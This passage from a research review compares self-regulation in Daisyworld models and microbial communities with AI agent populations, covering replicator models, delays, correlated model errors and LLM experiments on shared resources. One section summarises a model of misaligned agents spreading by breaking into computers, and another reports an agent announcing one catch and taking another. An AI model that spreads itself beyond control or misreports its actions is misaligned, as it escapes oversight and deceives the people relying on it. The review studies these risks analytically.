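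These runs show stability growing over time, but they don't test regulation against forcing, because nothing outside the system changes the carrying capacity. In *What doesn't kill Gaia makes her stronger*, Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne (2024) added forcing by suddenly cutting the carrying capacity, so that life survived only in refuges. Some of the simulated worlds died out. The survivors ended up with larger and more stable populations than in alternative histories without the shock. Arthur and colleagues attribute this to the chance to explore new arrangements, though some of the difference could simply reflect which worlds survived.

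### How long stable communities last

*Notes from the Greenhouse World* (Worden, 2009) follows whole communities on a model planet until they die out. Each species consumes one gas from the atmosphere and releases another, and the mixture of gases determines the temperature, on a scale from 0 to 100. A species can live only within 10 degrees of its preferred temperature, which evolves in small random steps. The atmosphere is perfectly mixed, so there are no local communities to compete with one another.

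In the simplest case, one species that prefers 20 degrees releases a greenhouse gas on a planet that would otherwise be at 0. The gas warms the planet to nearly 30, the most the species can tolerate. As the species adapts to the heat, the planet gets warmer still, until the preferred and actual temperatures meet at about 48. This temperature is stable and suits the species, but it would have killed its ancestors.

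Worden also generated communities at random. Most were not viable at first, and some of their species died out. Each extinction left a simpler community with different feedbacks, and this usually continued until a stable one emerged. Worden then added new species with random traits, which sometimes destabilized the community and restarted the process. One community, whose species could tolerate 16 degrees either side of their optimum, stabilized 17 times and passed through more than 25 structures before everything died.

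Total collapse typically came after 10 to 30 changes in structure. If each change had an even chance of being fatal, collapse would come after two changes on average. The observed figures suggest a risk of roughly 3–10% per change, so Worden seems right that fatal combinations are much rarer than harmless ones. But even at 3%, a community would have about a one in twenty chance of surviving 100 changes. Worden suspects that a community with a species in every niche would become immune to newcomers, but had too few simulations to test this.

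A community can also stay stable while some of its members die. In one case, a species adapted to the climate and began to use its gas more efficiently. This left less for a species further down the chain, which slowly starved.

### Bacteria that kill themselves with acid

Real microbes can fail much faster. In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew a soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus* in a medium with 1% glucose. The bacteria turned the sugar into acids, which lowered the pH from 7 to about 4. They can't survive at that pH, and no living cells remained within 24 hours.

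To check that acidity was the cause, Ratzke and colleagues added phosphate buffer, which resists changes in pH. At 10 millimolar, all the bacteria died, and at 100 millimolar they survived. At 26 millimolar, a small starting population survived, while a large one poisoned itself. When the researchers moved a hundredth of such a culture into fresh medium each day, its numbers swung up and down, since a crowded day led to a sparse one and vice versa.

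Moderate doses of an antibiotic, alcohol or salt, which normally harm bacteria, could save these bacteria by slowing their growth enough to keep the acid in check. Giving them less sugar had the same effect.

*Paenibacillus* has a preferred pH and grows badly away from it, so it has the hump-shaped response that stabilised the models. But nothing brings the pH back up once it has fallen. Daisyworld cools when the daisies that warm it die, because heat escapes into space, whereas the acid the bacteria produce stays in the test tube. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table above, where every component pushes the variable down until it is too low for any of them to tolerate.

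Ratzke and colleagues also looked for self-destruction in other species. From 119 soil bacteria, they picked the ones that changed the pH most and reported results for 21. With little buffer, five died (though they grew with more), four grew more slowly, eleven were largely unaffected, and one did better. About a quarter of these strong pH-changers therefore destroyed themselves, but this is weak evidence of how common self-destruction is among bacteria in general. They speculate that natural selection doesn't eliminate it because a bacterium that eats sugar slowly to protect the others is outcompeted by its faster neighbours.

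The opposite feedback is also dangerous. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* describes the bacterium *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes*, which raises the pH and does better at high pH. It survives only if enough cells are present to raise the pH. Adding buffer, which rescued *Paenibacillus*, makes it harder for this species to survive because more cells are needed to produce the same change.

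### Selecting and sealing whole communities

Some researchers breed whole communities of microbes. They grow many communities side by side, measure a property of each and use the best to start the next round. In 2000, for instance, Swenson and colleagues selected communities for their ability to break down a pollutant, 3-chloroaniline. Lenton and colleagues report that such selection can work, and that it doesn't seem to do so merely by favouring a single species that produces the desired property.

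These experiments show that a community can pass on its effect on the environment, which selection between communities requires. But the experimenter decides what counts as best, so the goal is designed. Experiments that mix communities come closer to selection without a designed goal. When researchers combined several communities of methane-producing microbes, the most efficient one came to dominate without anyone selecting it.

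In *Closed microbial communities self-organize to persistently cycle carbon* (2021), de Jesús Astacio, Prabhakara and colleagues sealed a single-celled alga and bacteria from local soil in eight airtight vials, each with 20 millilitres of liquid. The vials received only light, for 12 hours a day. In the light, the alga turns carbon dioxide into organic matter and oxygen, which the bacteria turn back into carbon dioxide. Oxygen dissolves much less readily than carbon dioxide, so the gas pressure in a vial rises by day and falls by night, and the size of this change indicates how much carbon is cycling.

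All eight vials cycled carbon for about 50 days, at 10 to 30 micromoles a day. Each had started with about 200 micromoles of organic carbon, so it cycled an amount equal to most of its carbon every 4 to 20 days. The alga alone produced no measurable cycle. With *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, it cycled only about a quarter as much carbon as the soil communities and couldn't sustain the cycle, perhaps because *E. coli* can't digest the starch that the alga makes. The eight communities ended up with different species but similar metabolic abilities.

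The researchers then opened the vials, diluted the contents twentyfold with fresh medium and resealed them. They did this three times, and the cycling rate at the end of each round did not differ significantly from the previous round's. The communities returned to a similar state after a large disturbance, which suggests an attractor. This is weaker evidence of regulation, because nobody applied a sustained disturbance and compared the response with that of a vial whose feedback had been cut. Nobody designed these communities, but the response has a long history, as their members had evolved in soil, where other organisms' waste is a normal source of food.

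*The failure and revival of closed microbial ecosystems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment that went less well, using the same species of alga with bacteria from a different soil. The daily pressure swings averaged 18.7 hectopascals for eight days, then stopped. They later resumed, averaging 7.2 hectopascals between days 31 and 45 but only 5.0 over the final days, 46 to 54. The bacteria had become less diverse, and compounds that are hard to digest had built up in the water. The later figures come from very few vials, because sensor faults had removed six of the original twelve and the researchers opened others for analysis, leaving two at the end.

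Diversity may partly explain why some of these systems succeed and others fail. In *Closed ecosystems extract energy through self-organized nutrient cycles* (2023), simulated communities with enough species almost always settled into stable recycling of several nutrients. Under weak light, different sets of species recycled nutrients at very similar rates, but under stronger light the rates depended more on which species were present.

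### A Daisyworld for the test tube

*Paenibacillus* died because nothing counteracted the acid it made. *A synthetic microbial Daisyworld* (Maull, Pla Mauri and colleagues, 2024) proposes pairing an engineered strain of *E. coli* that makes lactic acid with another that makes ammonia, which is alkaline and would neutralize the acid. Both strains grow best at pH 7 and would live in a vessel with a steady flow of fresh medium. The paper contains a genetic design and a mathematical model, but no living version.

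In the model, the two strains keep the pH close to 7 while the pH of the inflow ranges from 3 to 12. Adding a third strain that doesn't affect the pH barely disturbs this regulation, even when it grows faster than the other two. This matches the result for grey daisies, and both results cover only cheats that do no damage. The regulation is designed, since the engineers would choose both strains for their opposite effects.

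Maull and colleagues also simulated communities of up to 30 species with random pH preferences and random effects on the pH, running 200 communities of each size. Some settled at a constant pH, some fluctuated indefinitely, and some collapsed. Collapse and endless fluctuation were common with few species and rare with many.

This agrees with the other models in which diversity helps, but two features of the test made survival easier. Nothing outside the community pushed on the pH, which started at 7, near the middle of the range the species preferred. Small numbers of every species also kept arriving from outside, so no extinction was permanent. Separate runs did add random disturbances to the pH, and the four communities shown in the paper all dampened them.

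An experiment with living bacteria could test the model directly. In the model, when the strains produce neither acid nor ammonia, the pH exactly follows that of the inflow. An experimenter could grow such strains in one vessel and the acid-producing and ammonia-producing pair in another, change the pH of the inflow to both, and measure how much of the change the pair cancels. Repeating this with random mixtures of soil bacteria would show how often they happen to include strains that push the pH in both directions.

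## Mathematical models of AI agent populations

An AI population could regulate a shared variable the way Daisyworld does only if something corresponds to each part of the model. The table lists some candidates.

| Daisyworld | AI population |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Load on a shared service, the price of computing, or the size of a common stock |
| Brightening sun | Rising demand from outside the population |
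| Black and white daisies | Types of agent that push the variable up or down |
| Growth and death | Operators copying, paying for or dropping agents |
| Limited ground | Limited budgets, or a limited amount of work |
| Heat escaping into space | Sellers adding capacity when the price is high |

Unlike daisies, which spread by themselves, AI agents spread because people and companies run more of them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat the choices of developers, consumers and regulators about which models to use, copy or ban as a form of selection. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates one version of this with 512 users who run AI assistants. The users compare results in pairs, and the less successful one tends to copy the model and general attitude the other chose for their assistant. Users can't copy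 an assistant's exact strategy, because even the person running it usually doesn't know it.

Bankruptcy can have the same effect. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their standing instructions. One market paid 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and charged one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote. At first the average answer took 309 tokens, so a typical agent lost about 209 units a round and used up its starting balance of 1,000 in five rounds. A new agent then replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents.

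After 25 rounds, the average answer took only 160 tokens. Accuracy did not affect payments, but it fell from 37% to 10% because agents that skip intermediate steps make more mistakes. No agent knew the payment rules or got any feedback. A second market fined wrong answers and charged nothing for tokens, and accuracy there rose to 94%. Copying and bankruptcy can therefore change a population quickly without the agents aiming at anything. But neither market regulated anything, since the agents had no shared variable to influence.

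### A minimal model

The following model is the author's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that agents of two types buy computing from the same market. Heavy users push the price up, and light users bring it down by leaving more capacity free. Let $x$ be the share of heavy users, and let $E$ be how far the price is above the level at which both types are equally profitable. Then

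$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -s\,x(1-x)\,E, \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = P + b\,(2x-1) - cE.$$

The left-hand equation is a replicator equation, in which types that do better than average increase their share of the population. When computing is expensive, heavy users earn less than light ones and operators drop them, at a rate that depends on $s$. (The types can also spread without any copying. Sato and Crutchfield, in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derived equations of this kind from agents that learn by trial and error, so a type can gain share when existing agents switch to it.)

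In the right-hand equation, $P$ is the push from outside demand, and $b$ is the most the agents can add to or subtract from this push. The last term moves the price back towards normal at rate $c$, for instance because sellers add capacity.

Suppose that $b = c = 1$, $P = 0.5$, and the population starts with equal numbers of each type. In the control case, which has no feedback, operators never change their agents, so the share of heavy users stays at one half and $E$ settles at 0.5. When operators do respond, the share falls to 0.25. The agents then push the price down by 0.5, which cancels the outside demand, and $E$ returns to 0.

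The correction is complete because the mix keeps changing as long as $E$ differs from zero, as in Daisyworld. Nobody chose the set point, which is the price at which heavy and light users earn the same. It could be far above what all other buyers of computing would like to pay. The population also needs some help from the sellers, because with $c = 0$ the mix and the price would cycle endlessly.

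### Four ways to break it

| Version | Final share of heavy users | Final $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| Working model, $P = 0.5$ | 0.25 | 0 |
| Mix frozen at one half, $P = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Selection reversed, $P = 0.5$ | 1 | 1.5 |
| Push too strong, $P = 1.5$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Heavy users only, $P = 0.5$ | 1 | 1.5 |
| Selection delayed by more than 1.15, $P = 0$ | keeps swinging | keeps swinging |

Reversing the sign of selection makes heavy users do better when $E$ is high. They take over, and the price ends up three times as far from its set point as it would have been with no response. The same reversal could easily happen with the load on a service. If the service is slow, agents that send every request five times may get their answers sooner. Operators copy those agents, and the service slows down further. Under a flat monthly fee, the load doesn't affect what an operator pays, so $s$ is zero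 and the mix of agents doesn't change.

Whether an AI population regulates a variable therefore depends heavily on contracts and prices, which people set. An operator can often leave others to bear the harmful effects of its agents' behaviour, whereas a daisy can't avoid the temperature of the ground it grows on.

When $P$ is larger than $b$, the agents cannot fully offset it. Every heavy user disappears and the agents push the price down by 1, so a push of 1.5 leaves 0.5 uncorrected. Any further rise in demand then raises the price by the full amount. If demand falls back to $P = 0$, the light users at first hold $E$ at −1. Heavy users would become profitable again and regrow from any that remained, but if operators had deleted the last one and nobody built another, $E$ would stay at −1.

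Selection cannot produce a response in a population with only one type. The factor $x(1-x)$ is zero, so a rise of 0.5 in $P$ raises $E$ by the full 0.5. Selection can itself reduce a population to one type. In 8 of Pilgrim and colleagues' 10 runs with a charge for tokens, the final population descended from just one of the 20 founders. This never happened when they removed and copied agents at random instead.

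Delay is the subtlest of the four. Suppose operators respond to the price as it was $\tau$ time units ago. With $s = 2$ and $P = 0$, the two equations combine, near the balance point, into

$$\frac{d^2E}{dt^2} + \frac{dE}{dt} = -E(t-\tau).$$

A swing of constant size and frequency $\omega$ satisfies this only if $\omega^2 = \cos\omega\tau$ and $\omega = \sin\omega\tau$. Squaring both equations and adding them gives $\omega^4 + \omega^2 = 1$, so $\omega = 0.786$ and $\tau = 1.15$. Swings die away if the delay is shorter than this. If it is longer, operators are still dropping heavy users after the price has come down, so the swings grow until the mix approaches its limits.

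One time unit is roughly how long most of a price disturbance takes to fade without help from the agents. If that is a week, operators who act on figures more than about eight days old will destabilise the price. Faster selection corrects disturbances more quickly but requires fresher information. Doubling $s$ to 4 cuts the tolerable delay to 0.54, and halving $s$ to 1 raises it to 2.5.

### Delay and variety in published models

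Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, analyses a similar equation. A share $x$ of agents gains an advantage $a$ by breaking an institution's rules, and the institution punishes them at a cost $C$, with a probability $p$ that depends on how common rule-breaking was some time ago:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,\bigl[a - C\,p\bigl(x(t-\Delta)\bigr)\bigr].$$

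Without delay, the share of rule-breakers settles where the expected punishment equals the advantage, at $x^*$. It starts to oscillate once the delay exceeds

$$\Delta_c = \frac{\pi}{2\,C\,x^*(1-x^*)\,p'(x^*)}.$$

Here $p'(x^*)$ is how sharply punishment increases as rule-breaking becomes more common. A stricter punishment threshold therefore reduces the allowable delay, as faster selection does in the minimal model.

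Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network and compared three decision rules: acting at random with fixed probabilities, reacting to the latest alarm level, and learning from past rewards. A run counted as a runaway if more than 40% of the population showed the most disruptive behaviour at any point in the second half of the run. Populations of reactive agents were all stable with no delay, but 96% ran away when the delay was eight steps or more. Populations of learning agents ran away in 66% of runs at a delay of 20 steps, though only about 42% of their runs were stable even with no delay.

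The agents with fixed behaviour never ran away. This isn't much of an advantage, because they can't overshoot for the same reason that they can't correct anything. (The institution in this model also has a designed goal, so the result bears on delay and not on whether order can arise without design.)

*Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) gives a more practical example, a phone network with two AI agents. One reserves spare capacity to keep connections fast, while the other removes spare capacity to save energy. Both act on old readings. If each agent's adjustment provokes a larger one from the other, the network cycles indefinitely, though the paper leaves the full proof of this result for later. Two opposed agents therefore do not guarantee rein control. The paper proposes a designed arbitrator as a remedy.

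Diversity among agents can help a population regulate itself. Hogg and Huberman (1991), in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, studied programs that chose between resources using delayed and imperfect information, which can produce chaotic swings. When the researchers increased the number of programs with successful strategies and reduced the number of others, the nearly uniform population became diverse and settled into a steady state. Wong, Lim and Gao (2005), in *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, likewise found that agents competing for resources behaved less badly as a group when they started with different preferences.

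Selection created variety in Hogg and Huberman's model and destroyed it in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, probably because the two differ in whether agents benefit from being unlike the others. In Hogg and Huberman's model, an agent does well by going elsewhere when the others all use the same resource, so several strategies survive. In the market, short answers saved tokens no matter what the other agents did, so one lineage could take over.

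However, the variety that selection creates may not stay at a safe level. According to *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, many different mixes of strategies can produce the same steady state. The population drifts among them as agents try out alternatives, and when it reaches a mix that can't absorb disturbances, a burst of instability follows. Someone watching only the shared variable would see nothing unusual until the burst began.

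Hammond and colleagues add that learning agents can behave much less predictably together than alone. Under modest conditions, one standard learning method reliably finds the best policy for a single agent, but several agents using it can cycle through policies forever. In some models, chaos becomes typical as the number of agents grows. Most of this work uses small, abstract games and simple learning rules, and they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the leading AI systems of early 2025.

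### A population with a planner

*Agentic Hives* (Garnier, 2026) applies the economics of growth to AI agents. Each family of agents in the population does a different job, such as perception or reasoning. A central program called the orchestrator divides computing resources among the families to maximise overall welfare. A family grows when one more agent would add more value than the resources it uses are worth, and shrinks when it would add less.

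Garnier describes several regimes. When families hardly affect one another and each additional agent adds less than the last, the population settles into one stable mix. When families help one another and one of them gets more productive as it grows, there may be several stable mixes, and the population's history determines which one it reaches. Economists call this indeterminacy. The mix may cycle when one family helps another that hinders it.

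The numerical examples don't support this. They all use logarithmic utility, which makes the effects between families cancel out of Garnier's growth equation. What remains is

$$\frac{dN_j}{dt} = w_j\eta_j - c_jN_j,$$

where $N_j$ is the size of family $j$, $w_j$ is the weight the orchestrator gives to its output, $\eta_j$ measures its returns to scale, and $c_j$ is the cost of each agent. Every family then settles at $w_j\eta_j/c_j$, whatever the others do, so a second equilibrium or a cycle is impossible. In the first example, the three families should settle at 0.245, 0.28 and 0.175. Garnier reports 4.2, 5.1 and 3.7.

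Garnier proves that welfare rises whenever the population is changing. This also conflicts with the claim about cycles, because a population that cycled would have to return to an earlier, lower level of welfare. Garnier states the theorem only for weakly linked families, but the step that shows welfare rising doesn't use that restriction.

Other models can still have several stable states or cycles. Dyke and Weaver's random systems, for example, often had more than one stable value. But *Agentic Hives* gives little reason to expect either in AI populations, and it includes no experiments. It is also a poor model of order without designed goals, because its orchestrator's goal is to maximise the welfare of the whole population.

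### Growth past a threshold

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) study the size of the population itself. They ask when a group of misaligned agents (agents pursuing aims their developers didn't intend) could keep growing by breaking into computers and starting more agents there. One motivation was a 2026 incident in which agents at OpenAI used a message board to coordinate unauthorised attacks on outside systems.

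If $N$ agents work together on each attempt, their number changes as

$$\tau\,\frac{dN}{dt} = N\,[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu].$$

Now $\tau$ is the length of an attempt, and $p(N)$ is the probability that it succeeds. A success adds $\kappa$ new agents for each existing one, and a fraction $\mu$ of agents is lost during each attempt, for example because someone shuts them down. The population grows when $p(N)$ exceeds $\mu/\kappa$.

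If agents work separately, the chance of success doesn't depend on their number, so the group either grows at any size or shrinks at any size. Cooperation changes this because larger groups succeed more often. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of failure falls as a power of group size:

$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}.$$

Suppose a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a 10% chance of success, growth requires a 20% chance, and $\beta = 0.035$. The 16 agents would die out, but a group of more than about 463 would grow. Ecologists call such a threshold a strong Allee effect, after the zoologist Warder Allee, who found that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone.

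The threshold is very sensitive to the inputs. Doubling $\beta$ from 0.035 to 0.07 would lower it from 463 to 86. With the original $\beta$ and a 12% success rate in the test, it would be about 240. A modest error in either measurement could therefore make a dangerous group look safe. Nobody has measured such a threshold in a real system. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but has published results on cybersecurity-related tasks only for groups of up to 16.

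This is positive feedback, so the population doesn't regulate itself in the model as it stands. It grows forever because computers to break into never run short and losses never become more frequent. Scarcity would limit this growth. Suppose $\kappa$ fell steadily as the population grew and reached zero at 20,000 agents. With Crawley and Tanaka's other numbers, a group of more than about 570 would grow to about 4,800 and stay there. If $\kappa$ reached zero at 10,000 agents instead, no group could grow.

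A population that held steady at 4,800 would be regulating itself in the sense used here, though few people would consider its stability desirable. It would recover from small losses, and if someone shut down half of it, the remaining 2,400 would grow back to 4,800.

### Foresight, intervention and shared errors

Like daisies, the agents in most of these models don't plan. Garnier's agents are passive, and Pilgrim and colleagues hid the payment rules to rule out strategy. Real agents and their operators may anticipate changes in the shared variable. In the minimal model, swings die out sooner if operators respond to where the price is heading as well as to its current level. But an operator who expects computing to get more expensive may buy as much as possible now, which raises the price and reverses the sign of selection. A large operator might also move the price on purpose. Itkin's results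 show how much the decision rule can matter, since changing it raised the runaway rate from 0% to 96% at the same delay.

Operators may also intervene in ways the replicator equation leaves out. The equation assumes that shares change gradually, but a company can replace all its agents in an afternoon. Hammond and colleagues point out that a single update by a model's developer could accidentally connect or disconnect a vast number of agents. Intervention can also stabilise a population. Crawley and Tanaka assume a constant rate of losses, but defenders would probably react more strongly to a larger attack. They also recommend that laboratories increase the number of agents gradually and measure the effect at each step. Both the defenders' reactions and the gradual increases would regulate the population from outside.

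The assumption that agents' mistakes cancel out has the most evidence against it. A smooth equation for the average agent works well for a large population only if the agents err more or less independently. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, which would give them the same weaknesses.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the effect with copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The copies bet against one another on which of two answers to a question was true. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two agents' errors, then $N$ agents are worth only

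$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The correlation was 0.70, so ten agents were worth about 1.4. Markets with 5 to 40 agents were right 66–70% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70%. However many copies join, the total can never exceed $1/0.70$, or 1.43.

The same arithmetic applies to a shared price. If each agent misjudges how much computing to buy by a typical error of 1, the average over a million independent agents has a typical error of 0.001. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.70, the typical error of the average is 0.84, so the population is nearly as erratic as one agent.

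Part of the correlation between agents' errors comes from training. Begin and colleagues found that in another model, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the kind of answers people prefer. Giving copies of the same model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Errors of models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, at which ten agents are still worth only 2.2 independent ones.

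Buying from several companies may help even less when the models are more capable. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three rival companies, on 568 forecasting questions.

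*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such figures depend on how independence is defined. Even unrelated models will agree more often than their average accuracy would suggest, because they will both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. This is a fair objection to the claim that models are too alike, but it does little to resolve the problem for regulation. If a thousand agents misjudge a sudden shortage together, the price moves just as far whether they share a flaw or the shortage was hard to recognise.

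None of these tests involved a shared resource, so they don't show how large the effect would be in a working market. But they undermine a crucial part of the comparison with daisies. Black and white daisies regulate because they respond differently to the same temperature. Heavy and light users that run on the same model could both wrongly respond to an outage by retrying, and both would then add to the load.

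## Experiments in which language models share resources

The models in the previous section relied on assumptions about how agents respond to a shortage. Since 2024, researchers have given small populations of language models a simulated lake, energy reserve or landscape to share, and observed how they respond when it runs short.

### A lake that five agents can empty

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known test. Five copies of one language model play fishers who share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, learn what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock never recovers. A run lasts 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

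A full lake can supply 50 tons a month forever, or 10 for each agent. Most of the models tested, all of which are now old, emptied it almost at once. GPT-4o did best across the three versions, with the resource lasting all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, compared with 46.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 40% for GPT-4-turbo.

Small errors grow quickly in this lake. A group that takes 55 tons a month instead of 50 starts successive months with 100, 90, 70 and 30 tons, and then has none. Below the ceiling, a stock of $h$ tons and a fixed total catch of $C$ lead to a stock of $2(h - C)$ the next month, so each missing ton becomes two, and the decline continues unless the group catches less.

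A group can survive without regulating itself if its agents habitually take a sustainable amount. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. Five GPT-4-turbo agents each took exactly 10 tons every month. GPT-4o agents averaged about 6 tons, which would keep the lake full even if they never checked the stock. GPT-4o-mini agents took 20 tons each in the first month, splitting the whole lake equally. In the standard version, nothing outside the group disturbs the stock, so survival doesn't show that the agents are regulating it.

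Both teams also changed the make-up of the groups. Piatti and colleagues gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. Curvo and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. After overfishing in the first month, the DeepSeek agents proposed a limit of 10 tons, the GPT-4o-mini agents cut their catches, and the DeepSeek agents took less than their share when the stock was low. The fish stock survived in every run with one GPT-4o-mini agent in the group, and in one run in three with two. With three, the stock collapsed in the first month.

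This is the clearest sign of self-regulation in these experiments, because the agents caught less after the stock fell. The evidence comes from only a handful of runs, though, and this didn't happen in every mixture of models. Four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted only 3.7 months on average. If the group caught 60 tons in the first month and each agent then took 10 tons every month, the lake would collapse in month four. The averages can't prove this happened, but they fit a group that habitually took a moderate catch and didn't reduce it when the stock fell.

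### Newer models, and real shortages

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) uses a gentler game, in which four agents share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds and whatever they leave doubles, up to $120. When all four had equal rights, GPT-5, o3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B kept the pool going in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in two of five.

The scoring probably contributes to GPT-4o-mini's success here. An agent earns 1 point for taking $3 from the pool and immediately earns 0.75 points for leaving it there, so it gives up only 0.25 points by showing restraint. Private advantage and the shared good therefore nearly coincide, as they do for daisies.

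Borah then let one agent, the "king", move last and take as much of what was left as it liked. GPT-4o still survived every run and o3 survived two in five, but the other four models, including GPT-5, survived none. Letting the king misreport the size of the pool to the others cut GPT-4o's survival rate to 60%. Across all eleven models in the study, the pool collapsed sooner when the dominant agent took more.

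An actual shortage is even harder for agents to handle. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) changed GovSim so that each of the five agents needs 7 fish a round. An agent that falls short uses up its savings and then starves. Rehm ran eight models five times each, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. The agents could always talk, and in half of the main runs they could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them.

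| Lake | Sustainable catch (the agents need 35) | Full 12 rounds with no starvation, without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinks to 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Shrinks to 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

The shrinking lake adds the forcing that the original lacked, and the agents almost never coped with it. The benefit of laws on the full lake is uncertain, since it was no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrected for six comparisons.

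In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found a similar threshold with an electricity reserve. In each run, four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) each had to keep their own power on for 24 rounds without communicating. Together they needed 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve that could hold 60 kWh. The prompt warned that heavy use could reduce everyone's future supply. The reserve stayed healthy when it could renew by 11 kWh or more per round. When it could renew by at most 9.17 kWh, it ran nearly empty in 29 of 30 runs.

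The healthy runs don't show that the agents were regulating anything. Under the simulation's growth rule, when peak renewal was 13.75 kWh, agents that drew 11 kWh every night regardless of the reserve's level would have kept it at roughly 43 kWh, because the reserve grows faster as it falls towards half full. The reserve regulated itself as long as demand didn't exceed peak renewal. Above that level, the agents had to cut demand, and switching off about 5% of their night-time total would have been enough.

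Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely selfish users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's. At 90% they would drain it, much as the language models did. Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain why the models drained the reserve, though the calculation doesn't show how they reason.

Newer models often sustain a shared resource when it is plentiful but usually fail when it is scarce. However, most of the models tested with scarce resources were small or mid-sized, and stronger ones may do better.

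### Talk, punishment and prompts

Communication seems to reduce overuse of shared resources. In GovSim, agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22% more than those that could. But agents in these games can break their promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent that publicly announced a catch of 0 fish and took 5, after working out that the lake could sustain it. In another round it announced 2 and took none because it didn't trust the others' reported catches.

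Punishment has worked less well. Economists study it with the public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), letting agents pay to punish one another slightly lowered contributions. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) punished the most generous players more, penalizing generosity instead of stinginess. A model with 32 billion parameters punished the stingy players.

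Rehm's agents had stronger tools but mostly did not use them. The smallest lake can supply 28 fish, exactly enough for four agents, so removing one member would bring the group's needs in line with the supply. Agents often proposed such laws, but only 3.4% of them passed under majority vote. In a controlled test, the same law passed 8.3% of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove, and 54.7% when the removal would happen in some later round. Most voters in the deferred case mentioned the removal in their explanations, so they hadn't overlooked it.

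Giving the agents a treasury of 100 units raised survival on this lake from 2.5% to 27.5%, and most of the surviving communities had all five members alive. Extra reasoning time raised survival by the same amount, but the surviving communities had always exiled members. Rehm's survival measure counts starvation but not exile as a loss, so a surviving community may be small. More reasoning helped less consistently in other experiments. In the energy experiment, it reduced Gemini's shortfall by more than three quarters but made no clear difference to GPT or Grok. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games.

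A sentence in the prompt can matter more than any of this, and whoever writes it then supplies a good part of the regulation. Piatti and colleagues told agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, and groups lasted four months longer on average. They describe this as a moral principle ("what if everybody does that?"), but the sentence also includes the sustainable amount, so the agents don't have to calculate it. In Rehm's voting test on the smallest lake, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%.

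### Populations that breed

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in which the number of agents can grow as well as fall, whereas in the lake experiments it can only fall. The simulation is based on Sugarscape, a classic model of simple creatures that gather food on a grid. Language-model agents on a 30 × 30 grid use 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gain 50 from each food source, and die when they run out of energy. They can share energy, kill a neighbour to take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce.

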